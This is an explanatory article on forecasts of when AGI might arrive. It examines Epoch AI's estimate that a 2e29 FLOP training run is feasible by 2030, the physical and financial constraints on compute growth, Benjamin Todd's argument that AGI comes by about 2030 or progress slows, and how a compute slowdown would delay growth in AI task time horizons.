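# Epoch AI's 2030 compute constraints in forecasts of when AGI arrives

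## What the Epoch AI report found and what it left out

Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, start from how much computation developers will be able to buy and use. A common reference point comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the resources going into AI. In August 2024 its researchers estimated that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with about 2e29 FLOP (2 followed by 29 zeros), roughly 10,000 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic.

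### Why forecasters count FLOP

A model's training compute is the total number of these steps that go into it. Forecasters like the measure because it has grown steadily. According to Epoch AI's September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, and anyone who extended the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably accurately. Training compute also tracks capability, though less closely. It accounts for a little under half of the variation in models' scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions.

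Better algorithms account for some of the rest by letting a developer reach the same performance with less arithmetic. Forecasters therefore often work with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer quadruples its training compute and also finds methods that need only a third of the arithmetic, effective compute rises twelvefold. The 2024 estimate covers only training compute, which is better measured than the gain from algorithms. In a 2026 essay listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Anson Ho calls algorithmic progress the least understood driver of AI progress.

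### Four constraints and one number

Epoch's researchers asked whether training compute could keep growing by about 4x a year through 2030. That is faster than the peak growth of mobile phone adoption (2x a year) or human genome sequencing (3.3x). The largest training runs in mid-2024 used around 5e25 FLOP, and six more years of 4x growth would bring that to about 2e29. The report's headline figure is therefore an extrapolation, which the researchers then checked against four possible constraints.

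| Constraint | What one developer might have by 2030 | Largest training run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, distributed across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Runs of at most about nine months | 3e30 to 1e32 |

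A 2e29 FLOP training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, meaning as much computing capacity as that many Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of the time. Epoch expected chip production to grow 30% to 100% a year, limited more by high-bandwidth memory and the packaging step that joins memory to processor than by silicon wafer manufacturing.

Data, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words), has the widest range of estimates. Under the usual rule for efficient training, developers enlarge the model and the dataset in proportion, so compute grows with the square of the data. The indexed web holds about 30 times as much text as the largest known training set of 2024, enough for a training run with about 900 times the compute, or 8e28 FLOP. A larger run would also need images and video, and Epoch could only guess how many text tokens those are worth.

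Latency limits the size of a training run. A model learns from batches of data one after another, and each batch has to pass forward and backward through every layer of the network. Past a certain batch size, adding more data to each batch stops helping much, so a very large run needs more sequential steps than fit into nine months. This limit is well above 2e29 FLOP.

Power binds first. To see how much a 2e29 run would draw, Epoch began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a run of 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and supporting hardware each chip needs about 1,700 watts, which makes 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected three changes to offset part of the increase. Chips would do four times as much arithmetic per watt. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, for another factor of two. And runs would last three times as long, spreading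 the same energy over more days. Multiplied together, that is a 24-fold saving:

5,000 ÷ 24 × 27 MW ≈ 6 GW

Epoch compared this demand with its central estimate of supply, in which US data center capacity grows from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, other uses take 60 GW, and AI gets the remaining 30 GW. The best-supplied company might hold a third of AI's share and put 80% of that into one run, which gives roughly 8 GW. That is enough for the run, though not by much. At the low end of Epoch's range for distributed training, the largest feasible run is a tenth the size of the headline estimate.

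The assumption about run length now looks the weakest. By September 2025 Epoch was noting reports that frontier training runs had settled at around two months, shorter than the 72 days Meta spent on Llama. Without the assumed threefold increase in run length, the same calculation gives about 17 GW, twice the central supply estimate. Developers have good reason not to lengthen their runs, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that the end of this trend could slow growth after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips.

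### What the estimate does not claim

Epoch's figure of 2e29 FLOP is an estimate of what is technically feasible, though people often cite it as a forecast. Epoch put the cost of the necessary cluster at hundreds of billions of dollars and thought it plausible that somebody would pay, but considered a proper analysis of the investment decision outside the report's scope.

Epoch only examined growth through 2030, and it did not find that scaling stops then. For electricity, it deliberately kept to the growth that utilities and independent analysts were already projecting. It noted that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity with three to five years' notice, and estimated that power infrastructure would cost only about 40% as much as the chips it supplies. If TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, devoted all its leading production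 lines to AI, the chip limit would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

The figure is for the largest single training run, and reading it as the amount of compute the world will have is a subtler mistake. The compute stock is all the AI chips a company or the world has running, for training, experiments and serving users. Epoch's 2024 calculation allowed one run to use about 26% of all AI capacity, but its 2025 estimate was that a frontier run in progress used only about 2.5%. No single company controls 26% of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

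Companies also spend most of their research budget on things other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at R&D compute, which covers training and experiments but not serving users. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024, and only about 10% went to the final runs behind released models. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 12%. The final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. To reach 2e29 FLOP on Epoch's assumptions, a developer would have to concentrate its chips on one model far more than any developer has so far.

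The estimate also doesn't include a date for AGI. Epoch states in its 2025 report that nobody knows how much more scaling AGI would take, or whether it also needs algorithmic advances that may not come by 2030.

### The 2025 update

Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, which extends the same extrapolation with another year of data. In it, Epoch AI projects training runs of about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, 1,000 times the compute used for the largest models of 2025. The earlier multiple was 10,000, and the drop mostly reflects a later and larger starting point. The new projection is half the earlier one of 2e29 FLOP, a difference well within the error of either estimate.

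Power looked like a harder obstacle than before, with the largest runs needing about 10 GW. That is more than three times as much power per unit of training compute as in 2024, roughly the increase that would result if developers gave up on longer runs. Data looked like less of an obstacle, even though developers might use up the stock of public human-written text before 2027. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so the model produces most of its own training material. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is thought to have turned tens of millions of human-provided tokens into trillions of generated ones this way for its R1 model.

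The 2024 report had set investment aside, but it became the key uncertainty. A cluster for a frontier training run in 2030 would cost about $200 billion. Epoch argued that spending plans already supported growth to 2028, and that AI companies' revenue, then tripling every year, could justify the remaining growth to 2030 if it kept rising.

### Where the largest runs stand now

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1e25 FLOP, and that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8e25. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took far more, about 4.6e26. In September 2026, the largest run in the summary on Epoch AI's website was still that of xAI's next model, Grok 4, at about 5e26. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) reports a newer, larger figure from The New York Times, which put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 1e27 calculations. Developers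 rarely publish these numbers, and when Epoch AI has to infer them from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

In size, the largest training runs so far are on the path to 2e29 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from 5e25 in mid-2024 gives 2e26 in mid-2025 and 8e26 in mid-2026, so xAI was well ahead of that path and OpenAI is about on it. Getting from 1e27 to 2e29 by the end of 2030 would take growth of 3.8x a year, or about 4.5x a year starting from Epoch's own record of 5e26. Recent growth has been slower, since the record has only about doubled since Grok-3.

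A change in how developers use compute explains much of the pause. Until 2024, most of a model's training compute went into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Developers then found that they could gain more with less compute from reinforcement learning and other post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra seems to confirm this. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

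Reinforcement learning still counts as training compute, so that shift alone need not move the largest training runs off their trend. Inference, the running of finished models, does not count, but it has also become a way to increase capability, since models do better when they reason for longer before answering. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. The size of the largest training run is therefore a poorer guide to what developers get out of their compute than it was in 2024.

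The hardware for larger runs is arriving on schedule or early. The 2024 report allowed for about 30 GW of AI data centers in the US by 2030, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that they will use 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, says one Microsoft site in Wisconsin should be able to do over 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027. That is nearly 5e27 FLOP, close to what a single model would need at that date to stay on the 4x line. If the largest runs fall behind over the next year or two, a hardware shortage is a less likely cause than developers choosing to use their chips for something else.

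### Two uses of the result

Forecasters conclude from the Epoch AI report that training compute can keep growing at about its present rate until around 2030. Evidence since 2024 supports this for power and chips, but forecasters are still assuming that developers will be willing to use all that compute on a single training run.

They also conclude that growth this fast cannot last much longer, and Benjamin Todd's argument that AGI comes by about 2030 or progress slows depends on both claims. Epoch did not model the years after 2030, but its figures point to two limits, chip supply and cost. In *AI in 2030*, the world's stock of leading AI chips grows 2.3x a year, while the compute used in the largest training run grows at least 4x. If run lengths stay the same, a run that occupied 2.5% of the stock in 2025 would occupy about 40% in 2030 and all of it around 2032. The price of the largest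 clusters has been rising 1.9x a year, and at that rate it would go from $200 billion in 2030 to about $2.6 trillion in 2034. Faster chip production would delay the first limit, but someone would still have to pay for the chips.

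## The argument that AGI comes by about 2030 or progress slows

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, published an influential version of this argument in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026 as 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. Todd's definition of AGI is slightly stricter than the usual one: a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The argument has six steps:

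1. AI progress comes from more compute and better algorithms.
2. Keeping up the current pace takes exponentially growing inputs: chips and money for compute, researchers and experiments for algorithms.
3. These inputs can keep growing at about their current rates until roughly 2028 to 2030.
4. They cannot grow that fast for long afterwards.
5. AGI is most likely to arrive while the inputs are growing fastest, so the yearly chance of reaching it peaks before about 2030 and then falls.
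6. The exception is if AI can by then sustain its own progress, either by earning the money for further growth or by doing the research itself.

### Which steps the Epoch report supports

Epoch's estimate that a 2e29 FLOP training run is feasible by 2030 supports only the claim that compute can keep growing until then. It supports that claim only loosely, because Epoch projected the largest single training run, while Todd mostly reasons about the total compute available for training and running AI. Todd says this total is growing 3x a year, while Epoch's own figures are a little lower, at 2.3x to 2.6x.

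Epoch's projection stopped at 2030, so the claim that growth must then slow needs other evidence. Todd points out that AI chips already take up about half of TSMC's most advanced production capacity, so their production cannot grow much longer by displacing phone chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a separate reason: larger projects take longer to build, and investors will want to see returns before paying for the next one.

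Todd judges whether algorithmic progress can continue by the growth of the research workforce, because each discovery makes the next one harder and a steady pace therefore requires more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the number of machine learning papers has doubled roughly every two years. At its recent rate of growth, OpenAI would have close to a million employees by 2035. Todd expects the workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade and to slow in the early 2030s, but concedes that it is hard to separate the people advancing AI from those selling it. This evidence is much weaker than Epoch's evidence on chips and power.

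Slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute for experiments. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on how strongly the two are linked.

### What Todd changed in 2026

In March 2025 Todd described two possible futures, one in which AI has transformative effects by around 2030 and one in which progress slows, and gave them about even odds. Money looked like a serious obstacle, because scaling up another tenfold after 2028 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the largest technology companies earned in a year. TSMC, however, could comfortably have made five times as many AI chips.

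By October 2026, frontier AI revenue had risen from over $10 billion to about $100 billion a year, and spare chip capacity was running out. Todd now thinks that money may well be available and that chipmaking equipment has become the bigger obstacle. He still puts the "moment of truth" around 2028–2032, as in the earlier version.

Todd's estimate of the slowdown did change. The 80,000 Hours update says that if compute growth falls to about 1.5x a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If growth in the research workforce also slows dramatically, it would take five to seven. Todd does not show the calculation, but his other figures give results within these ranges. He puts growth in training compute at 4x a year and in algorithmic efficiency at 3x, so effective compute grows 12x a year, or 144x in two years. If compute grows only 1.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency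 still grows 3x, the same gain takes 3.3 years. If both grow 1.5x, it takes 6.1 years.

Todd gave a more alarming number in the first version, writing that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by only 50% a year, developers would need more than 14 years, up from 2.5, to repeat the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That seems to be a mistake, or at least a different assumption, because the figure is correct only if their combined growth is about 50% a year. If each grows by 50%, the leap takes about eight years.

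The update also replaces the two futures with three scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | Todd's rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI has transformative effects within the next few years | 40% |
| Medium | Progress starts to slow around 2029, but AI gets there before 2036 anyway | 30% |
| Other, including long | AI remains weak at long, ill-defined work, and the world looks fairly normal for decades | 30% |

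These are personal judgments, which Todd says can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. They also considerably weaken the either/or choice between AGI by about 2030 and a slowdown, because Todd thinks AI is nearly as likely to become transformative after growth starts to slow as before. The first version mentioned such cases but gave them no separate probability, so the drop from 50% to 40% for the fast scenario doesn't show that Todd has become more skeptical.

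### Why slower growth would lower the yearly chance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same argument in June 2024, two months before Epoch's report. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that he once thought it unreasonable to concentrate so much probability on a single decade. His reasoning was that if nobody knew what AGI required, the probability should be spread over many decades.

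Aschenbrenner spread his uncertainty over tenfold increases in effective compute instead of over years. He estimated that developers would achieve about ten of these increases in the 2020s, whereas Moore's law at its fastest delivered 1 to 1.5 per decade. Much of the present growth comes from gains that developers can make only once. They have gone from spending a million dollars on a model to planning clusters that cost $100 billion or more, switched to chips specialized for AI, and drawn much of the world's technical talent into the field. Aschenbrenner summarized the argument as "this decade or bust" and expected "a slow slog" after the early 2030s.

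A simple illustration, with invented probabilities, shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose AGI needs up to ten more tenfold increases in compute, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the one that gets there. Each then carries a 10% chance. When compute grows 3x a year, developers cover 0.48 of a tenfold increase annually (the base-10 logarithm of 3), so the chance of AGI is 4.8% a year. At 1.5x they cover 0.18, and the chance is 1.8%. The yearly chance falls by a factor of

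log 3 ÷ log 1.5 ≈ 2.7

and this factor is the same however wide the range is.

Those chances are estimated from today. If the slowdown comes before AGI, the lower part of the range will have been ruled out, and each remaining step should get a higher chance. After five years of 3x growth without AGI, the 1.8% rises to 2.3%, about half of today's 4.8%.

The illustration so far ignores algorithms. Todd has them improving about 3x a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the figure at about 3.5x. If the ten steps are increases in effective compute, the size of the fall depends on what happens to algorithms once compute growth drops from 3x to 1.5x:

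| Algorithms after the slowdown | Growth in effective compute, before and after | Yearly chance, before and after | Factor by which it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep improving 3x a year | 9x → 4.5x | 9.5% → 6.5% | 1.5 |
| Slow to 2x a year | 9x → 3x | 9.5% → 4.8% | 2.0 |
| Slow to 1.5x a year | 9x → 2.25x | 9.5% → 3.5% | 2.7 |

If algorithms keep improving at their past rate, a compute slowdown alone does not much lower the chance of AGI arriving in a given year. A forecaster who expects that chance to drop sharply around 2030 has to believe that algorithmic progress depends heavily on growth in compute, or that a shortage of researchers will slow it at about the same time.

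The assumption that every step is equally likely matters even more. Many people think that AGI needs only somewhat more compute than developers use today. Suppose they put half of the probability on the next two tenfold increases and spread the other half over the following eight. If compute grows 3x a year, again leaving out algorithmic progress, developers get through the first two increases in about four years, with a 12% chance of AGI in each year. If growth then slows, the yearly chance as seen from today drops to 1.1%. Most of this elevenfold fall would have happened even without the slowdown, because developers would already have tried the most promising amounts of compute without reaching AGI.

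If compute growth slows while scaling still looks promising, AGI is only delayed, which is roughly Todd's medium scenario. Another tenfold increase in compute takes 2.1 years if compute grows 3x a year, and 5.7 years if it grows 1.5x a year.

For someone who thinks AGI needs far more compute than today, the yearly chance of it arriving may not peak before 2030. If each tenfold increase in compute has a 2% chance of being enough before the slowdown and a 20% chance after it, the yearly chance rises from 1% to 3.5% even as growth slows. Whether the peak comes before 2030 therefore depends on how much compute AGI is likely to need, as well as on the growth rates.

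A peak before 2030 does not make AGI likely by then, either. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that training compute cannot keep scaling beyond this decade and that the yearly probability of AGI "craters" afterwards. Yet he gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, which is after he expects the slowdown.

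### A version based on budgets

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by asking what happens when AI companies can no longer increase their budgets. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the computing speed of the systems used to train the leading models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The site it was to use in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would be about 160 times as fast as the GPT-4 system, which means growth of 3.55x a year.

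Most of that growth came from spending. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and Nesov expected the Abilene system to cost $22–28 billion, an increase of about 2.35x a year. The rest came from a rise of about 1.4x a year in the amount of compute a dollar buys. If the cost of a training system kept growing 2.35x a year, it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible. It would reach $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

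If budgets stop growing, only the 1.4x annual growth remains. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050. The $140 billion system at Nesov's stopping point could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP, which Epoch's projection of 4x annual growth doesn't reach until 2029.

Several replies to the post gave estimates of a milder slowdown. One commenter started from the supply of chips instead of budgets, and estimated that chip production would still grow about 1.3x a year and chip efficiency 1.2x, which together give 1.56x. Nesov reached nearly the same figure by allowing budgets to grow 1.1x a year, since the largest companies of 2050 will be richer than today's. That moves the date from 2050 to 2045. But he expected investment to fall in the early 2030s, then recover from a lower level.

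Another reply was that the slowdown could be worse. Chips improve because companies spend more and more on designing them, so if spending on chips levels off, the 1.4x may shrink as well. Nesov agreed that this would worsen the slowdown but saw no clear evidence that chip efficiency depends so closely on spending.

A third commenter thought the slowdown would take a while to show, because developers need time to learn how to use a much larger cluster, and researchers can keep finding better algorithms for a while with the compute they already have. The commenter expected that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress will become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. They guessed, with low confidence, that even if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Rapid progress in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence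 against the argument.

Events since 2025 have weakened two of Nesov's assumptions. The thread includes a guess that, without much better AI, the winning companies might level off at around $100 billion a year in revenue. Frontier AI companies together reached that level in 2026, and their revenue is still growing more than 3x a year. Nesov also saw signs that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. In one experiment, models trained this way did better with only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. Since then, AI has solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, so it seems unlikely that reinforcement learning has a low ceiling there. Whether it has one for work that is hard to check remains an open question.

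### Ways around the either/or

**AI revenue could pay for more growth well before AI can do its own research.** According to 80,000 Hours, frontier AI revenue grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel put the basic cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt, and said Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from serving its models. The company can spend the difference on training.

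Higher spending would probably delay the slowdown by years rather than decades. On Nesov's cost trend, raising the maximum anyone will pay from $140 billion to $1.4 trillion delays it by only 2.7 years. More money also doesn't immediately produce more chips. Todd cites an estimate that the world may be able to increase chip production by only about 20% a year from 2029, because a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. Todd also thinks that if revenue reached $10 trillion, as it would around 2030 on the current trend, the systems generating it would be close to AGI anyway.

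**A new method could need less compute.** Todd himself expects at least one new source of progress by 2030, similar to reasoning training, and notes that humans learn messy jobs with only a few decades of practice. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI still lacks continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he adds that if a human-like learner were close, the current approach of training on checkable outcomes would be doomed.

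If AGI depends on a new idea, the chance of finding it each year may not fall when growth in chips and researchers slows. Developers will have far more of both in 2032 than in 2026, even if the numbers are growing slowly by then. If every experiment had the same small chance of producing the right idea, the yearly chance would depend on how many experiments researchers ran, and it would keep rising after 2030, though more slowly. Todd's conclusion requires ideas to get harder to find, so that each new one takes more experiments than the last. That seems right for steady improvements in efficiency, which researchers can measure. There is much less evidence about rare breakthroughs, since by Todd's count one as fundamental as deep learning or the transformer comes along only about once a decade.

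**Governments or companies could slow down on purpose.** Todd's 40/30/30 split leaves out a major pause, and he names regulation as one of the two biggest reasons to expect slower progress. A war over Taiwan could also slow progress by cutting off the supply of chips. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. In either case, progress could slow before developers reach any of the limits Todd describes, and might speed up again later. The yearly chance of AGI could then have a second peak in the 2030s.

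**AI could stay weak at long, ill-defined work however much compute developers have.** Todd considers this the strongest case against AGI by 2030. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers they can check quickly, but much office work consists of deciding what to do, coordinating with colleagues and keeping track of years of context. If coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer gets less than twice as much done overall. Reliability is part of the same problem. In September 2026 the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person over 16 hours, but they reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about three hours.

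Todd replies that models are also improving quickly at messier tasks, from a lower starting point. Even if models remain poor at these tasks, they may speed up AI research, which involves a lot of coding and many results that are easy to check. Todd cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI tools already make programmers at AI companies about twice as productive. In that case, AI could sustain its own progress after 2030 without being AGI, a possibility the slogan omits.

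If it can't, companies will eventually run out of work that AI can do well, revenue will stop growing, and investors will stop paying for larger clusters. Progress would slow around the time Todd predicts, but because the models lacked useful work, so more chips or power would do little to help.

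## How slower compute growth would delay AI capabilities

How long a compute slowdown would delay AI depends on how far compute growth falls and how strongly that growth affects AI capabilities. Estimates of the second are much less certain, and AI progress in 2026 has been faster than one careful estimate would predict.

### Why compute may grow more slowly after 2028

AI chips already take about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so after one more doubling their output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories, called fabs, and equips them with ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. 80,000 Hours combines the estimate of 20% more chips a year from 2029 with a gain in chip efficiency of about 30% a year:

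1.2 × 1.3 ≈ 1.56x a year

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT's release. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If growth fell from 2.5x to 1.56x a year, the computing power sold each quarter would double every 19 months instead of every nine.

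More money could ease the limits on both chips and electricity. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the last five years, a small sum compared with the trillions that AI might earn. Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales stay at their current level, so another tenfold increase by 2030 would take about 40%. That would require many new power plants, but power is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could afford to pay two or three times as much for it.

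The companies that buy most of the chips may run short of cash first. A June 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total spending on AI chips and data centers at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

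Leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4x a year, while the world's grew about 3x in 2025. If two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute kept growing 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They could then grow only as fast as the industry, and sustaining 4x growth would require world spending to more than double every year. Epoch does not expect growth to stop at that point, since even flat spending adds more chips each year, and the chips keep improving.

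Training compute has a further limit, because a training run can usefully last only so long. Epoch AI found that frontier runs had been getting about 1.4x longer each year since 2020. The best length depends on how fast chips and algorithms are improving. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, a simple model puts it at

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years

or about 8.6 months. Epoch expected developers to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs have already settled at about two months, developers have lost this source of growth early. Training compute that grew 4x a year while runs were lengthening would grow 2.9x without that help. Developers could still get a one-time fourfold increase by going to the limit later.

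### How lead times add up

Chips, power and money might all be available in principle and still arrive late. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho made this argument in their September 2025 post for Epoch AI. Lead time is the time from planning an investment in compute to using what it buys, and it gets longer as the investment gets larger:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
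| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time rises by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment. These delays would matter less if investors committed to the whole expansion at once, which would be worthwhile according to GATE, Epoch's economic model. Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand in steps, because a thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

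Delays add up if each step has to wait for the one before. Edelman and Ho start from OpenAI's compute in 2025, worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but they expect longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

A simple rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the lead time gives about the same result. Growth of 2.2x is about a third of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so each 2.2x step adds about 0.34 years. The first step takes 1.34 years instead of one, the second takes 1.68, and the fifth takes 2.7, so all five take about ten years instead of five.

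The answer depends heavily on lead times growing by one year per tenfold increase, a figure Edelman and Ho do not use consistently. They later write that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold, as if eight months had been their main estimate. The same rule would put the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2033 with eight months, and in about 2032 with four. Their table fits a year better, since lead time rises by about four years between buying chips and building a fab, over a little more than three tenfold increases.

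Edelman and Ho also give reasons the delay might be smaller. Investors would not need to wait for a finished product if benchmarks could predict its economic value. Companies can build faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, and they can apply for permits before they have the funding. A government crash program or robots on building sites could shorten lead times further. The delay also applies to a company's whole compute stock, so a developer could keep its training runs growing 5x a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips.

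The largest developers have not slowed down so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending is growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, which spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue has grown so quickly that investors have had less reason to wait. That weakens the financial half of the argument, but a new fab still takes years to build. Developers can avoid that wait only as long as they can take over chips from other users.

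### From compute growth to longer tasks

Forecasters need a measure of capability to translate slower compute growth into a delay. Many use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each AI model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

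In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derived how this trend depends on compute. Their first equation makes time horizon Y a function of effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the gain from algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how researchers improve algorithms, where E is the compute they use for experiments:

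growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

More experiments speed up progress, while dividing by A^β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If E grows at a constant rate, A eventually does too. Its growth rate is constant only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of R&D compute, effective compute then grows 1 + λ/β times as fast as R&D compute.

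R&D compute and time horizon had both grown at steady exponential rates, which is possible in this model only if the function F is a power law. Each doubling of effective compute then multiplies time horizon by the same factor, so the growth rate of time horizon is always proportional to that of compute. If compute takes twice as long to double (growing 2x a year instead of 4x, for example), the doubling time for time horizon goes from seven months to fourteen.

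Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If the power law holds, each family should form a straight line on a logarithmic plot, with the same slope for both. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the families over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its larger models on too little data for their size. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%.

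This is decent support for the power law, though it comes from only two families. Algorithms were the same throughout each family, so the evidence does not test the other half of the model, in which algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows.

The three researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They forecast that AI would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI still has further to go when the slowdown begins. For example, if each doubling takes a year longer, a milestone four doublings away arrives four years late.

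The delays could also be longer if the lines really do flatten at the top. Each further increase in compute would then improve AI capabilities less, and AI would become able to do one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

### Why time horizons grew faster in 2026

The trend has sped up since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At OpenAI, R&D compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate until 2025, which makes it easy to see what the model would predict for other rates of compute growth:

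| Growth in R&D compute | Implied doubling time of time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.56x a year (Todd's figure for after 2029) | 19 months |
| 2.5x (new chip capacity since 2024) | 9 months |
| 3.3x (roughly the trend to 2025) | 7 months |
| 5.2x (4x spending, with compute 1.3x cheaper each year) | 5 months |
| 10x | 3.6 months |

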